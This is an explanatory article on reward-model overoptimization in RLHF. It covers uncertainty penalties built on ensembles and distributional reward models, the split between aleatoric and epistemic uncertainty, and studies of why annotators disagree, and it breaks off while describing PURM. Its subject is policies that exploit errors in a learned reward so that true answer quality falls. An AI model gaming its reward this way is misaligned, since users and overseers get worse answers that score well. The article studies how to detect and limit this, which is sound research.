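# Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Reward Penalties Against Overoptimization

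## What are the two kinds of uncertainty in a learned reward?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a common way to turn a language model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. Developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. They then ask annotators to choose the better of two answers to a prompt, and use many thousands of these choices to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any prompt and answer a single score. Finally, the language model, called the policy, generates answers to new prompts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to make high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model replaces the annotators at this stage, so training reinforces bad answers that it mistakenly scores highly as readily as good ones.

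One defence against overoptimization is to lower the reward wherever the reward model is uncertain. But a reward can be uncertain because people disagree about which answer is better, or because the reward model had too little data. These two causes need different remedies.

### From comparisons to a score

The usual link between comparisons and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, set it out for language models. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Then

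P(annotator prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

If two responses have equal rewards, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored response a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. The formula depends only on the gap between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities.

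The policy then trains to maximize

average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities over answers have moved from those of the model it started as. The KL penalty discourages this drift, and β sets its strength. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) starts from the known solution to this objective, in which the best policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by exp(reward/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. At β = 1, an answer with reward 1 becomes about 2.7 times as likely, relative to an answer with reward 0, as it was under the starting model.

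### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, were the first to measure carefully what happens when this optimization goes too far. Human labels cost too much for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard in place of people. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with its scores and used them to train smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. As a policy trained against a proxy, the proxy's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose for a while and then fell. This second phase, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers declines, is called overoptimization.

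For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, the gold score followed d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL distance and a and b are constants for a given reward model. The gold score therefore peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and his co-authors chose this formula on data up to n = 1,000 and confirmed it up to n = 60,000. More training data raised the gold score and lessened its decline, though below about 2,000 comparisons the proxies hardly beat chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early, leaving the policy at an earlier point on the same curve. The authors caution that this result may depend on the training settings.

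How far, then, can a given amount of data carry a policy? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain in true reward grows as

√(min{log M, K})

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL distance the policy may travel. Distance beyond roughly log M buys nothing and risks overoptimization. The logarithm makes this a stingy law, since ten times as many comparisons extend the useful distance by only about 2.3 units. They prove it for an idealized case with independent, normally distributed rewards. Then they test it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, where it explains 97% to 99% of the variation. In the theory, random noise in the labels leaves the form of the law alone and alters only a constant in the guaranteed gain. The limit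 comes from how little the comparisons reveal about the answers.

In both studies, the gold standard is a single model with one set of preferences. Its labels may be noisy, but there are no groups of annotators who prefer different answers.

Independent, normally distributed noise in the proxy cannot by itself explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy equals the true reward plus such noise, selecting for a high proxy score selects partly for noise, but the true reward still rises. When true reward and noise have equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true reward on average. Gao and colleagues infer that either the noise has a different distribution or the proxy fails in some other way. Zhang and colleagues point to distribution shift, in which the changing policy produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, making its scores unreliable.

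### The penalty in its simplest form

If the errors lie where the reward model has little to go on, an estimate of its uncertainty could warn the policy off. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds, a set that machine learning researchers call an ensemble. They scored each answer with

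penalized reward = mean of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

where λ sets how harsh the penalty is. The idea is that an answer which exploits an error in one model will often fail to exploit the others. The scores then spread out, and the penalty eats up the gain. (Since rewards have no natural zero, two models can rank every answer identically and still differ by a constant. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, includes a training term that pulls all scores towards zero, so that such offsets do not pass for uncertainty.)

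Coste and colleagues tuned λ by trial, and Hahami and colleagues derive a value for it. Let an adversary replace the believed distribution of an answer's reward with a worse one, at a cost of β per unit of KL divergence between the two. The worst average reward the adversary can reach is −β log E[exp(−r/β)], with E the average over the believed distribution. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the expression reduces to

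μ − σ²/(2β)

which is the penalty above with λ = 1/(2β). The result depends on using the same β for the adversary and for the policy's own KL penalty, a choice they make for simplicity, so it is a sensible default and nothing firmer. They also attach a condition: the variance is useful only if it tracks true epistemic uncertainty.

### What would remove the uncertainty?

The terms come from statistics. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, distinguishes the two kinds by whether more information could reduce them. Uncertainty about how a coin will land is aleatoric, because studying past tosses doesn't help predict the next one. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would settle it (it means head).

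A single probability doesn't distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The probability of heads is one half for a coin known to be fair, and also for a coin whose bias is completely unknown. From a hundred tosses, we would learn a lot about the unknown coin's bias but nothing new about the fair coin's.

Aleatoric uncertainty in a learned reward is the spread in human judgements of an answer that remains however many labels developers collect, given what the reward model receives as input. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, attribute it to differences between people and to shifts in one person's mood and context. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more labels of the right kind would remove it. Another million labels on cooking questions, for example, would do little to reduce it for a prompt about tax law.

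Hüllermeier and Waegeman also split epistemic uncertainty into two parts. The first arises because training on finite data finds only an estimate of the best model the architecture allows, and more data improves that estimate. The second arises because the architecture may not allow any model that fits the truth, which more data cannot fix. They concede that the second part is very hard to measure and that in practice people usually assume it is negligible, which is somewhat justified for large neural networks because they can express almost any function.

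### The line depends on the inputs

Suppose a prompt asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and an answer argues for the ban. Three quarters of the annotators would rate this answer 2 on the reward scale, and one quarter would rate it −2. If the reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, the ratings have a mean of 1 and a variance of 3 (0.75 × 1² + 0.25 × 3²). Ten thousand more labels would give more precise estimates of the mean and variance, but the variance itself would stay at 3.

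If the input also includes a tag for the annotator's camp, the reward is 2 for one camp and −2 for the other, with no spread within either. The model can now learn the variation that was irreducible without the tag. Clarifying the prompt can have the same effect. If annotators disagree over a summary because some wanted one line and others a full page, stating the desired length in the prompt removes much of the disagreement.

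Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that adding features generally lowers aleatoric uncertainty but raises epistemic uncertainty, because the richer model needs more data to fit. In their example, two classes of data points overlap when one feature is measured and separate cleanly when a second is added. In the car-ban case, the minority supplies one label in four, so a reward model with the extra input has to estimate the score of −2 from a quarter of the data. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023), a statisticians' account of the same terms, states that reducibility "depends heavily on what is defined as knowledge". For a reward model, developers decide what counts as knowledge when they choose its inputs.

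They make a second choice when they pick the statistical model. *RewardUQ* explains in an appendix that plain Bradley-Terry assumes each answer has one fixed reward and all randomness lies in the annotator's choice between two answers. Under that assumption, the reward has no aleatoric uncertainty. If annotators compared the car-ban answer with one that everybody scores at 0, they would choose the car-ban answer about 69% of the time overall, which plain Bradley-Terry converts to a reward of about 0.8. Two camps with firm views and a single population with a mild preference could both produce that number. A distributional reward model instead outputs a probability distribution over scores for each answer, commonly a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. The variance can then reflect disagreement among annotators, so a penalty on variance can take that disagreement into account.

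### Adding the two together

With several distributional reward models in hand, one can calculate both kinds of uncertainty for the same answer. Let each model predict a mean and a variance, and imagine drawing a reward by picking one of the models at random and then sampling from its distribution. The law of total variance, a basic identity of probability theory, gives the variance of such draws:

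total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means

Under any one model, the average squared reward equals the reward's variance plus the square of its mean. Averaging this over the models and subtracting the square of the overall mean leaves the two terms on the right.

Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, use the identity to separate the two uncertainties in neural networks. The average of the predicted variances is the spread that would be left if one knew the right network weights, so it is the aleatoric part. The variance of the means arises only because the weights are uncertain. It is the epistemic part, and it typically shrinks as data comes in. (They give a version in terms of entropy as well, though Hüllermeier and Waegeman have doubts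 about entropy, and some about variance too, as measures of ignorance.)

An example with three reward models shows why the split matters. On a contested prompt such as the car ban, all three models have seen plenty of labels, and each predicts a mean reward of 1 with a variance of 3. On an unfamiliar prompt, unlike anything in their training data, each predicts a variance of only 1/3, but their means are −1, 1 and 3. If we divide by the number of models, as Coste and colleagues do, the variance of those means is (4 + 0 + 4)/3 = 8/3. The table uses λ = 0.5, the value Hahami's formula gives for β = 1.

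| | Contested prompt | Unfamiliar prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted means | 1, 1, 1 | −1, 1, 3 |
| Predicted variances | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| Average variance (aleatoric) | 3 | 1/3 |
| Variance of means (epistemic) | 0 | 8/3 |
| Total variance | 3 | 3 |
| Reward with a penalty on the total | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Reward with a penalty on the variance of means | 1 | −0.33 |

A penalty on the total variance subtracts 1.5 from the reward of both answers. At β = 1, the policy would have made each answer 2.7 times as likely relative to an answer with reward 0, but with the penalty it makes each about 0.6 times as likely. The penalty is meant to suppress the answer to the unfamiliar prompt, because the three models' predictions for it differ. For the contested prompt, all three models make the same prediction, that most people like the answer and some strongly dislike it, but the penalty still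 suppresses that answer.

Total uncertainty is also a poor guide to which points to label next. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on small artificial problems, including a curve whose noise varied from place to place and whose 750 data points lay mostly in three clusters. Epistemic uncertainty was highest in the gaps between the clusters, but total uncertainty did not pick out these gaps. They then used each measure to choose new points to label over 150 rounds. Choosing by epistemic uncertainty gave better predictions on two of the three problems and about the same on the third, where the two measures rose and fell together. The same arithmetic applies to a reward model that reads free text, though these tests used tiny networks on much simpler problems with known noise.

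Lou and colleagues measure both uncertainties and propose to discard or penalize data where either is high, because they hold that a high value of either shows that the reward model cannot give a confident and reliable score. This has some appeal for a fixed dataset, since a score with a wide spread is a weak training signal whatever the cause. It looks worse once new labels arrive. If annotators label the unfamiliar prompt until the three means settle at 1, the total variance falls from 3 to 1/3 and the penalized reward rises from −0.5 to 0.83, while the contested answer stays at −0.5 however many people judge it.

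## Why do annotators disagree about which answer is better?

A penalty on the spread of human judgements lowers the reward of every answer that annotators disagree about. This makes sense when they disagree because only some of them noticed a mistake, but less sense when they disagree because only some of them like long answers. Outsiders could rarely tell how common each case was, because developers tended to publish datasets with only the majority vote of several annotators. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) released the individual labels behind two such datasets and looked for the causes of disagreement.

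### Two datasets with every label kept

MultiPref contains about 10,000 comparisons, each consisting of a prompt and two answers. Four annotators judged each comparison, choosing the better answer or a tie and marking any preference as slight or significant. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models with such strength labels, two of the four held a graduate degree in the relevant field and two were ordinary crowdworkers.

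HelpSteer2 contains about 12,000 comparisons. For each one, three to five annotators from a pool of roughly 1,000 people in the United States scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues turned the scores into preferences, counting a difference of 1 as a slight preference and 2 or more as a significant one.

They called a pair diverging if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better, leaving out pairs where every label was a tie or a slight preference. 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverge. If both sides must have a significant preference, the shares fall to 11% and 15%. So in about seven in ten of MultiPref's diverging pairs, only one side had a significant preference.

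They also report Cohen's kappa, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones. It is 1 when annotators agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. The kappa is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. *HelpSteer2* (2024), the paper that introduced the second dataset, reports 0.706 for helpfulness, but this was calculated after its creators had kept only the three annotators who agreed most on each sample and removed people who often disagreed with others. They later dropped about 10% of the samples because the helpfulness scores still differed by more than 2 points. The two kappas may not measure quite the same thing, but the public release contains less disagreement than the annotators expressed, so any spread a reward model learns from it will be too narrow.

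### What the disagreements are about

Zhang and colleagues studied 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and identified ten categories of causes for the disagreement. A pair can fall into more than one category. The table gives the share of diverging pairs in each category.

| Category | What divides the annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Each answer fits a different valid reading of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
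| Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Style, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | How much knowledge to assume in the reader | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | Whether safety is a reason to decline | 16% | 0% |
| Capabilities | Whether the model should say that it cannot do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Comply versus refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
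| Refuse versus refuse | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or broken text in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer describes itself as a robust and scalable server, and the other prints the server's command line and waits for input. Both fit the prompt. Another user asks whether gold or silver makes a better necklace for a gift, and the annotators choose between a 356-word answer about factors to consider and a 53-word answer saying that it depends on the person. A third prompt asks for ideas for a video game about overthrowing the US government, and one answer refuses while the other starts designing the game.

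The zeros in the HelpSteer2 column are probably due to the choice of prompts. MultiPref includes prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, and these naturally produce refusals.

The authors found factors such as complexity, verbosity or an underspecified prompt in over 75% of the disagreements. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste, not annotators' errors, and that developers are wrong to treat it as noise.

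The conclusion is plausible, but the samples are small. With about a hundred pairs, a share of 14% has a margin of error of roughly 7 points either way. The percentages in each column add up to about 160, so a pair has about 1.6 causes on average. The table therefore can't show whether a long answer with a mistake lost votes for its length or for the mistake. Three of the authors independently labelled 50 further pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2.

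More seriously, none of the ten categories covers careless labelling. The "Errors" row is for faults in the answers, such as invented facts. Two answers nearly always differ in length or format, so someone looking for a reason for a disagreement can usually find one, even if an annotator clicked the wrong button.

The overall share of diverging pairs does not rule out carelessness either. If all annotators shared the same preferences and each picked the better answer 88% of the time, as the Bradley-Terry model predicts for a reward gap of 2, four annotators would still split on 1 − 0.88⁴ − 0.12⁴, or 40%, of the pairs. This is almost exactly MultiPref's figure, although the calculation ignores ties and the strength of preferences.

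### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe all these causes with one piece of mathematics. They define hidden context as any information that affects an annotator's judgement but that the reward model doesn't receive. Write u(a, z) for the utility of answer a when the hidden context is z. An annotator with context z picks whichever answer has the higher utility and tosses a coin if the two are equal. Then

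P(annotator prefers A to B) = P(u(A, z) > u(B, z)) + ½ P(u(A, z) = u(B, z))

where the probabilities on the right run over the hidden contexts. Apart from ties, z settles every choice, so the randomness in the labels comes entirely from z.

In the paper's main example, a company trains a college admissions assistant on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The hidden context is family income. Most customers don't want information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students, so the assistant learns to leave it out.

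Mixed labelling instructions fit the same formula. Anthropic's HH dataset combines comparisons in which annotators looked for helpfulness with others in which they looked for harmlessness, and z is the instruction they were following. Missing information fits too: z could be the day of the week, if it affects people's judgement and the reward model doesn't receive the date. For plain noise, let μ(a) be a person's settled utility for an answer, and let u(a, z) be μ(a) plus a random error with a standard normal distribution, independent for each answer. The difference between two such errors has variance 2, so

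P(annotator prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A gap of 1 gives 76%, close to the 73% of the Bradley-Terry model.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also work out what a standard reward model learns from such data, assuming unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers and a model that can represent any reward function. The model ranks answers by their Borda count, a term from voting theory for the average probability that an annotator prefers an answer to the alternatives. Borda count reflects how often people prefer an answer but not how strongly. Suppose that advice on application essays is worth 1 to every student, while advice on the Pell Grant is worth 10 to the 20% with low incomes and nothing to the rest. The grant advice has the higher average value, 2 against 1, but 80% of students choose the essay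 advice. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these choices gives the essay advice a reward about 1.4 higher.

The formula covers both slips and differences of taste, so we can't use it to tell which of them caused a given disagreement. The parts of z that describe an annotator's income or taste stay much the same from one label to the next, while slips vary from label to label. One can tell them apart by giving the same person the same pair twice.

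### Asking the same person twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to one of their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to personal facts about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of cases. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

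If someone leans towards one answer and picks it with probability p each time, they will repeat their choice with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 68% means p = 0.8, so about one label in five went against the person's own leaning. For the "much better" pairs p is about 0.85, a little below the 0.88 at which such slips alone would split 40% of MultiPref's pairs. These numbers are rough because the formula ignores people who switched to "about the same", and with 75 judgements the 68% has a margin of error of at least 10 points.

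If annotators disagreed only because of slips, two people would agree with each other as often as one person agrees with himself. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 63% for agreement between people on Anthropic's HH dataset, close to the 68% for self-agreement. This is weak evidence that stable differences of taste explain little of the disagreement, the opposite of what Zhang and colleagues concluded. It is weak because the two figures come from different people judging different answers. A proper test would measure both rates on the same pairs.

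*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports how often annotators agreed with themselves and with each other when rating the similarity of two answers on a five-point scale. When annotators rated 24 pairs again after a long delay, they gave the same overall rating 16 times and never moved by more than one point. Two different annotators came within one point of each other in only 78% of comparisons. Annotators were thus more consistent with themselves than with each other, as one would expect if they had stable standards of their own. However, 24 repeats is very few, and judging similarity is not the same as choosing the better answer.

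In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that annotators always have a preference to measure. In PRISM, a dataset of conversations that people around the world rated on a 100-point scale, one annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and gave it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange at least 15 points apart, and judged that 25 of them had no real opinion behind them. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the count doesn't show how common it is. A second dataset, PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful prompts were, gives a better idea. When the same person rated two differently worded prompts with the same meaning, the scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time.

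The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated content as less harmful than the other half did, by 13 points on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, since someone who rates nearly everything at 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If the rest is real, annotators' mistakes shift the average rating as well as widening the spread, and more labels from the same people won't correct the shift.

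Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate the sources of disagreement by modeling each label as the combined result of the item's ambiguity, the annotator's stable habits and the circumstances of the moment. They tested the model on 500 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, with four annotators who reviewed the labels two months later. When they counted a departure from the consensus as an error, the variance was 0.55 between items, 0.09 between annotators and 0.05 between rounds. When they instead counted the labels that annotators themselves later rejected, the variance between items fell almost to zero and the variance between annotators rose to 1.41. That last estimate is very uncertain because there were only four annotators. Still, the main source of error depended on the definition of a correct label, much as the division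 between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the reward model's inputs.

### Four causes that a penalty should not confuse

Careless labels provide little information about the answer. If annotators share a preference, enough labels will reveal it, though individual labels will still differ. People presumably make more mistakes when an answer is long or technical, so a penalty on the spread of labels would count against such answers even when they are good.

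With an ambiguous prompt, the spread disappears once the user explains which reading they meant, and an answer that covers both readings may reduce it too. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), a paper on labelling in language research, prefers "variation" to "disagreement" because "disagreement" implies that the views cannot all be right. Instructions to annotators can also be ambiguous. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so repeat labels from the same annotator won't expose the problem, and the remedy is to rewrite the instructions.

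People's preferences differ in stable ways, so annotators still disagree after they have all understood the prompt and the instructions. For example, low-income students want to hear about the Pell Grant and most other students don't, and neither group is mistaken. Only information about who is asking would remove this disagreement.

When only some annotators notice an error, their labels can look exactly like those from a difference of taste. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of a multiplicative group, and an answer recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which is a method for listing prime numbers. A mathematician would mark the answer down every time, while someone who judges by fluency might like it every time. Repeat labels would then show two groups that consistently disagree, as they would for a difference of taste.

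To separate these two cases, researchers have to tell the annotators about the mistake and ask again. Most would then agree about the sieve, but students who had read about the Pell Grant would still want different things. A prompt is contested only if informed annotators prefer different answers to it. A split between the experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref is easier to check, and would suggest that the experts had spotted something the crowdworkers missed. A penalty on disagreement does nothing about an error that every annotator misses, because that error causes no disagreement.

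## How does a reward model learn to predict a spread as well as a score?

At every training step, a policy writes new answers that no annotator has seen. To penalize disagreement, developers therefore need a reward model that predicts from the text alone how widely people's judgements would spread. An ordinary reward model might already do this indirectly, if it gave nearly equal scores to two answers whenever people were divided between them.

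### Decisive scores on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues checked this with the individual labels of MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They trained Bradley-Terry models on both datasets, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters. On HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which learn to predict each answer's 1-to-5 rating by minimizing squared error. They trained each model once on aggregated labels and once with every annotator's label as a separate example, then ran both versions on 500 held-out pairs.

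The regression model trained on aggregated labels scored the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed on a winner, and 0.86 apart when most of them called a tie. The average gap was 1.22 on diverging pairs. It rose to 1.34 on pairs where annotators had significant preferences in both directions, so the model separated the answers more on the most divided pairs than on diverging pairs in general. Training on every label shrank the gap to 0.68 for agreed pairs and 0.34 for ties, but Zhang's team report that diverging pairs still got gaps similar to those of agreed pairs.

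A Bradley-Terry model trained on every label should in principle learn a score gap of zero wherever the votes split evenly. This is hard in practice because each pair has only a few labels, and the model must predict from the wording alone whether people would disagree about a pair it has never seen.

The researchers also tested whether a small gap could detect divergence. They measured this by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen diverging pair as more likely to diverge than a randomly chosen non-diverging pair. A perfect detector scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. Only pairs with significant preferences on both sides counted as diverging. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.438 and 0.489, and the regression models scored 0.481 and 0.488. Two larger public reward models, tested only on MultiPref, scored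 0.494 (Skywork-Reward, 27 billion parameters) and 0.400 (Nemotron-Reward, 70 billion).

All eight numbers are below chance. Each test set probably held only 55 to 75 diverging pairs, which gives a margin of error of about 0.07, so only Nemotron's result is clearly worse than guessing. The numbers probably fall below chance because reward models give similar answers similar scores, and annotators mostly agree about those answers. Answers that divide people tend to differ visibly, for example when one refuses and the other complies.

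### A distribution learned from comparisons

Siththaranjan and colleagues use a method they call distributional preference learning, which trains a distributional reward model on only the usual comparisons. The predicted spread is meant to show how much an answer's value varies with the hidden context.

In the mean-and-variance version, the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer. To predict a comparison, imagine drawing one score for each answer from its normal distribution and choosing the answer with the higher draw. The difference between two independent normal draws is also normal, so

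P(annotator prefers A to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)²))

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the annotator's choice. If every σ is 1, the formula reduces to the one for plain noise, with √2 in the denominator. Letting σ vary between answers allows some to have wider distributions than others.

The categorical version drops the normal distribution. It fixes n evenly spaced scores and outputs a probability for each. The predicted preference sums over all combinations of a score i for A and a score j for B:

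P(annotator prefers A to B) = Σ p(i | A) × p(j | B) × w(i, j)

where w is 1 if score i is higher than score j, ½ if they are equal and 0 if it is lower. Again, the loss is the negative logarithm. In the car-ban example, the network could put a probability of 0.75 on a score of 2 and 0.25 on −2. Against an answer that everybody scores at 0, it would predict that 75% of annotators choose the car-ban answer.

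Siththaranjan's team first tried both versions on an artificial problem in which each alternative is a number a between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, its utility is a. From 0.8 upwards, its utility is 2a for half of the annotators and 0 for the other half, so the average is still a but the annotators disagree. Both versions correctly gave wide distributions to the alternatives above 0.8. An ordinary reward model ranks by Borda count, which here ranks 0.9 and 0.4 equally, though 0.9 has more than twice the average utility.

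To summarize a whole dataset, they define

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average of the variances)

The denominator is again the total variance, but over answers instead of reward models. An r² of 1 would mean that the text explains all variation in the scores, and 1 − r² is the share the model attributes to hidden context. They trained on the two halves of Anthropic's HH dataset, separately and together, without including in the model's input which instruction the annotators had followed.

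| Training data | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions r² is lowest for the combined data, as expected, because mixing two instructions adds hidden context. The order of the three datasets is therefore informative, but the values are less so. On the same helpfulness data, one version attributes 11% of the variation to hidden context and the other 37%. If the normal distributions were right and all answers had the same spread, two annotators would agree on a random pair with probability ½ + arcsin(r²)/π. For an r² of 0.89 that is 85%, but annotators agree only 63% of the time on this dataset. Some of the difference must come from the choice of pairs, because two answers to the same prompt are closer in quality than two random answers.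 Comparisons within a prompt also do not fix the level of the scores from one prompt to the next, and an r² calculated over a whole dataset counts differences in level as variation that the text explains.

The means are as accurate as ordinary scores. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, the mean-and-variance model trained on the combined data picked the annotators' choice 68.4% of the time, against 68.2% for a standard model, and the categorical model 66.2%. (Siththaranjan's team went on to use the spread against jailbreaks, prompts written to extract harmful answers.)

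### What comparisons cannot identify

Suppose that 76% of annotators prefer A to B. The mean-and-variance model fits this figure if the means are 1 apart and both standard deviations are 1, because 1/√2 is 0.71 and Φ(0.71) is 0.76. It fits equally well if the means are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 2, because 2/√8 is also 0.71. More labels on this pair would make the estimate of the 76% more precise but would not distinguish between the two fits.

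An evenly split pair is the extreme case, since a gap of zero between the mean scores fits it whatever the standard deviations are. Voters would split evenly between two answers that everybody finds equally good, and also between two answers that divide the population into opposing camps. A penalty on disagreement should treat these cases very differently, but the vote is the same in both.

Comparisons with other answers can help. Suppose every annotator gives a third answer, C, a score of exactly 1. If A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, half of the annotators will prefer A to C. If A has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, 69% will. These predictions differ only because C's score stays at 1 while A's mean and standard deviation double. If we double C's score as well, the second prediction falls back to 50%, and no comparison can distinguish the two sets of numbers.

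For n answers to one prompt, the model has to learn n means and n standard deviations. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, so comparisons have to determine 2n − 2 numbers. Each of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs of answers provides one preference rate. Two answers give one rate for two unknowns, and three answers give three rates for four unknowns. There are at least as many rates as unknowns only with four or more answers, and estimating each rate takes many labels. Preference datasets usually have two answers per prompt, so the network also relies on what it learned from similar prompts and on the assumptions that scores are normal and independent.

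Such assumptions work when they are true. *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning* (Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger, 2026) studied simulated drivers who choose routes through a road network. When its model assumed the right family of distributions, it recovered the distribution of the drivers' preferences from only how often they used each road, up to transformations that leave the choices unchanged. Nobody knows the right family for real annotators.

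The categorical version of distributional preference learning has a similar problem. Its loss uses only the order of the scores, so comparisons cannot test the assumption that the scores are evenly spaced. For example, if everybody scores one answer at 0, and another answer has a 0.75 probability of scoring 2 and a 0.25 probability of scoring −2, changing the second answer's scores to 0.5 and −0.5 would leave the predicted votes the same but divide the variance by 16.

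Siththaranjan et al. prove that no method can always rank answers by their average utility from comparisons alone, however many it has. In the Pell Grant example, the grant advice has a higher average utility than the essay advice because it is worth 10 to low-income students. If it were worth only 2 to them, its average would drop to 0.4 and the essay advice would have the higher average, but the votes would be the same.

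The reward's unit is arbitrary, but it affects penalties based on variance. Suppose answer A has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and answer C has a score of 0.25 with no spread. If the penalty is half the variance, A keeps a reward of 0.5 and beats C. Doubling all the scores and standard deviations changes none of the predicted comparisons, but A now has a mean of 2 and a variance of 4, so the penalty reduces its reward to 0 and C wins with 0.5. A penalty on the standard deviation avoids this problem because it doubles when the mean does. Developers who penalize the variance have to tune λ again for every reward model.

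### Keeping the logistic curve

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, (PURM) also predict a mean and a standard deviation from comparisons, but keep the Bradley-Terry formula. They draw the gap z between the two rewards from a normal distribution with mean μ(A) − μ(B) and variance σ(A)² + σ(B)², and average the logistic function over the draws:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = average of 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

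The integral has no simple solution, so they estimate it by sampling. The logistic function adds noise of a fixed size, which sets the unit for the scores and their spreads. A gap of 1 with standard deviations of 1 now predicts a preference of about 67%, and a gap of 2 with standard deviations of 2 predicts about 73%. Different combinations of gap and spread can still give the same prediction, since a gap of 1 with no spread also gives about 73%.

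A reward model can learn a spread from preference labels even though the labels don't include one. When the model already gives the chosen answer the higher mean, the average difference between the two scores lies where the logistic curve bends downwards, so a smaller variance raises the predicted probability of that choice. When the model gives the chosen answer the lower mean, the average difference lies where the curve bends upwards, so a larger variance raises that probability. Training therefore shrinks the variance where labels confirm the model's ranking and increases it where they contradict it. The same is true of the mean-and-variance formula. Contradictions can come from divided opinions, careless labels or a model that hasn't learned the task, and all three widen the distribution.

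PURM doesn't use the standard deviation as its measure of uncertainty. Sun and his co-authors argue that a wide distribution can still be certain if it lies far from all the others. They use the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures how far two distributions overlap:

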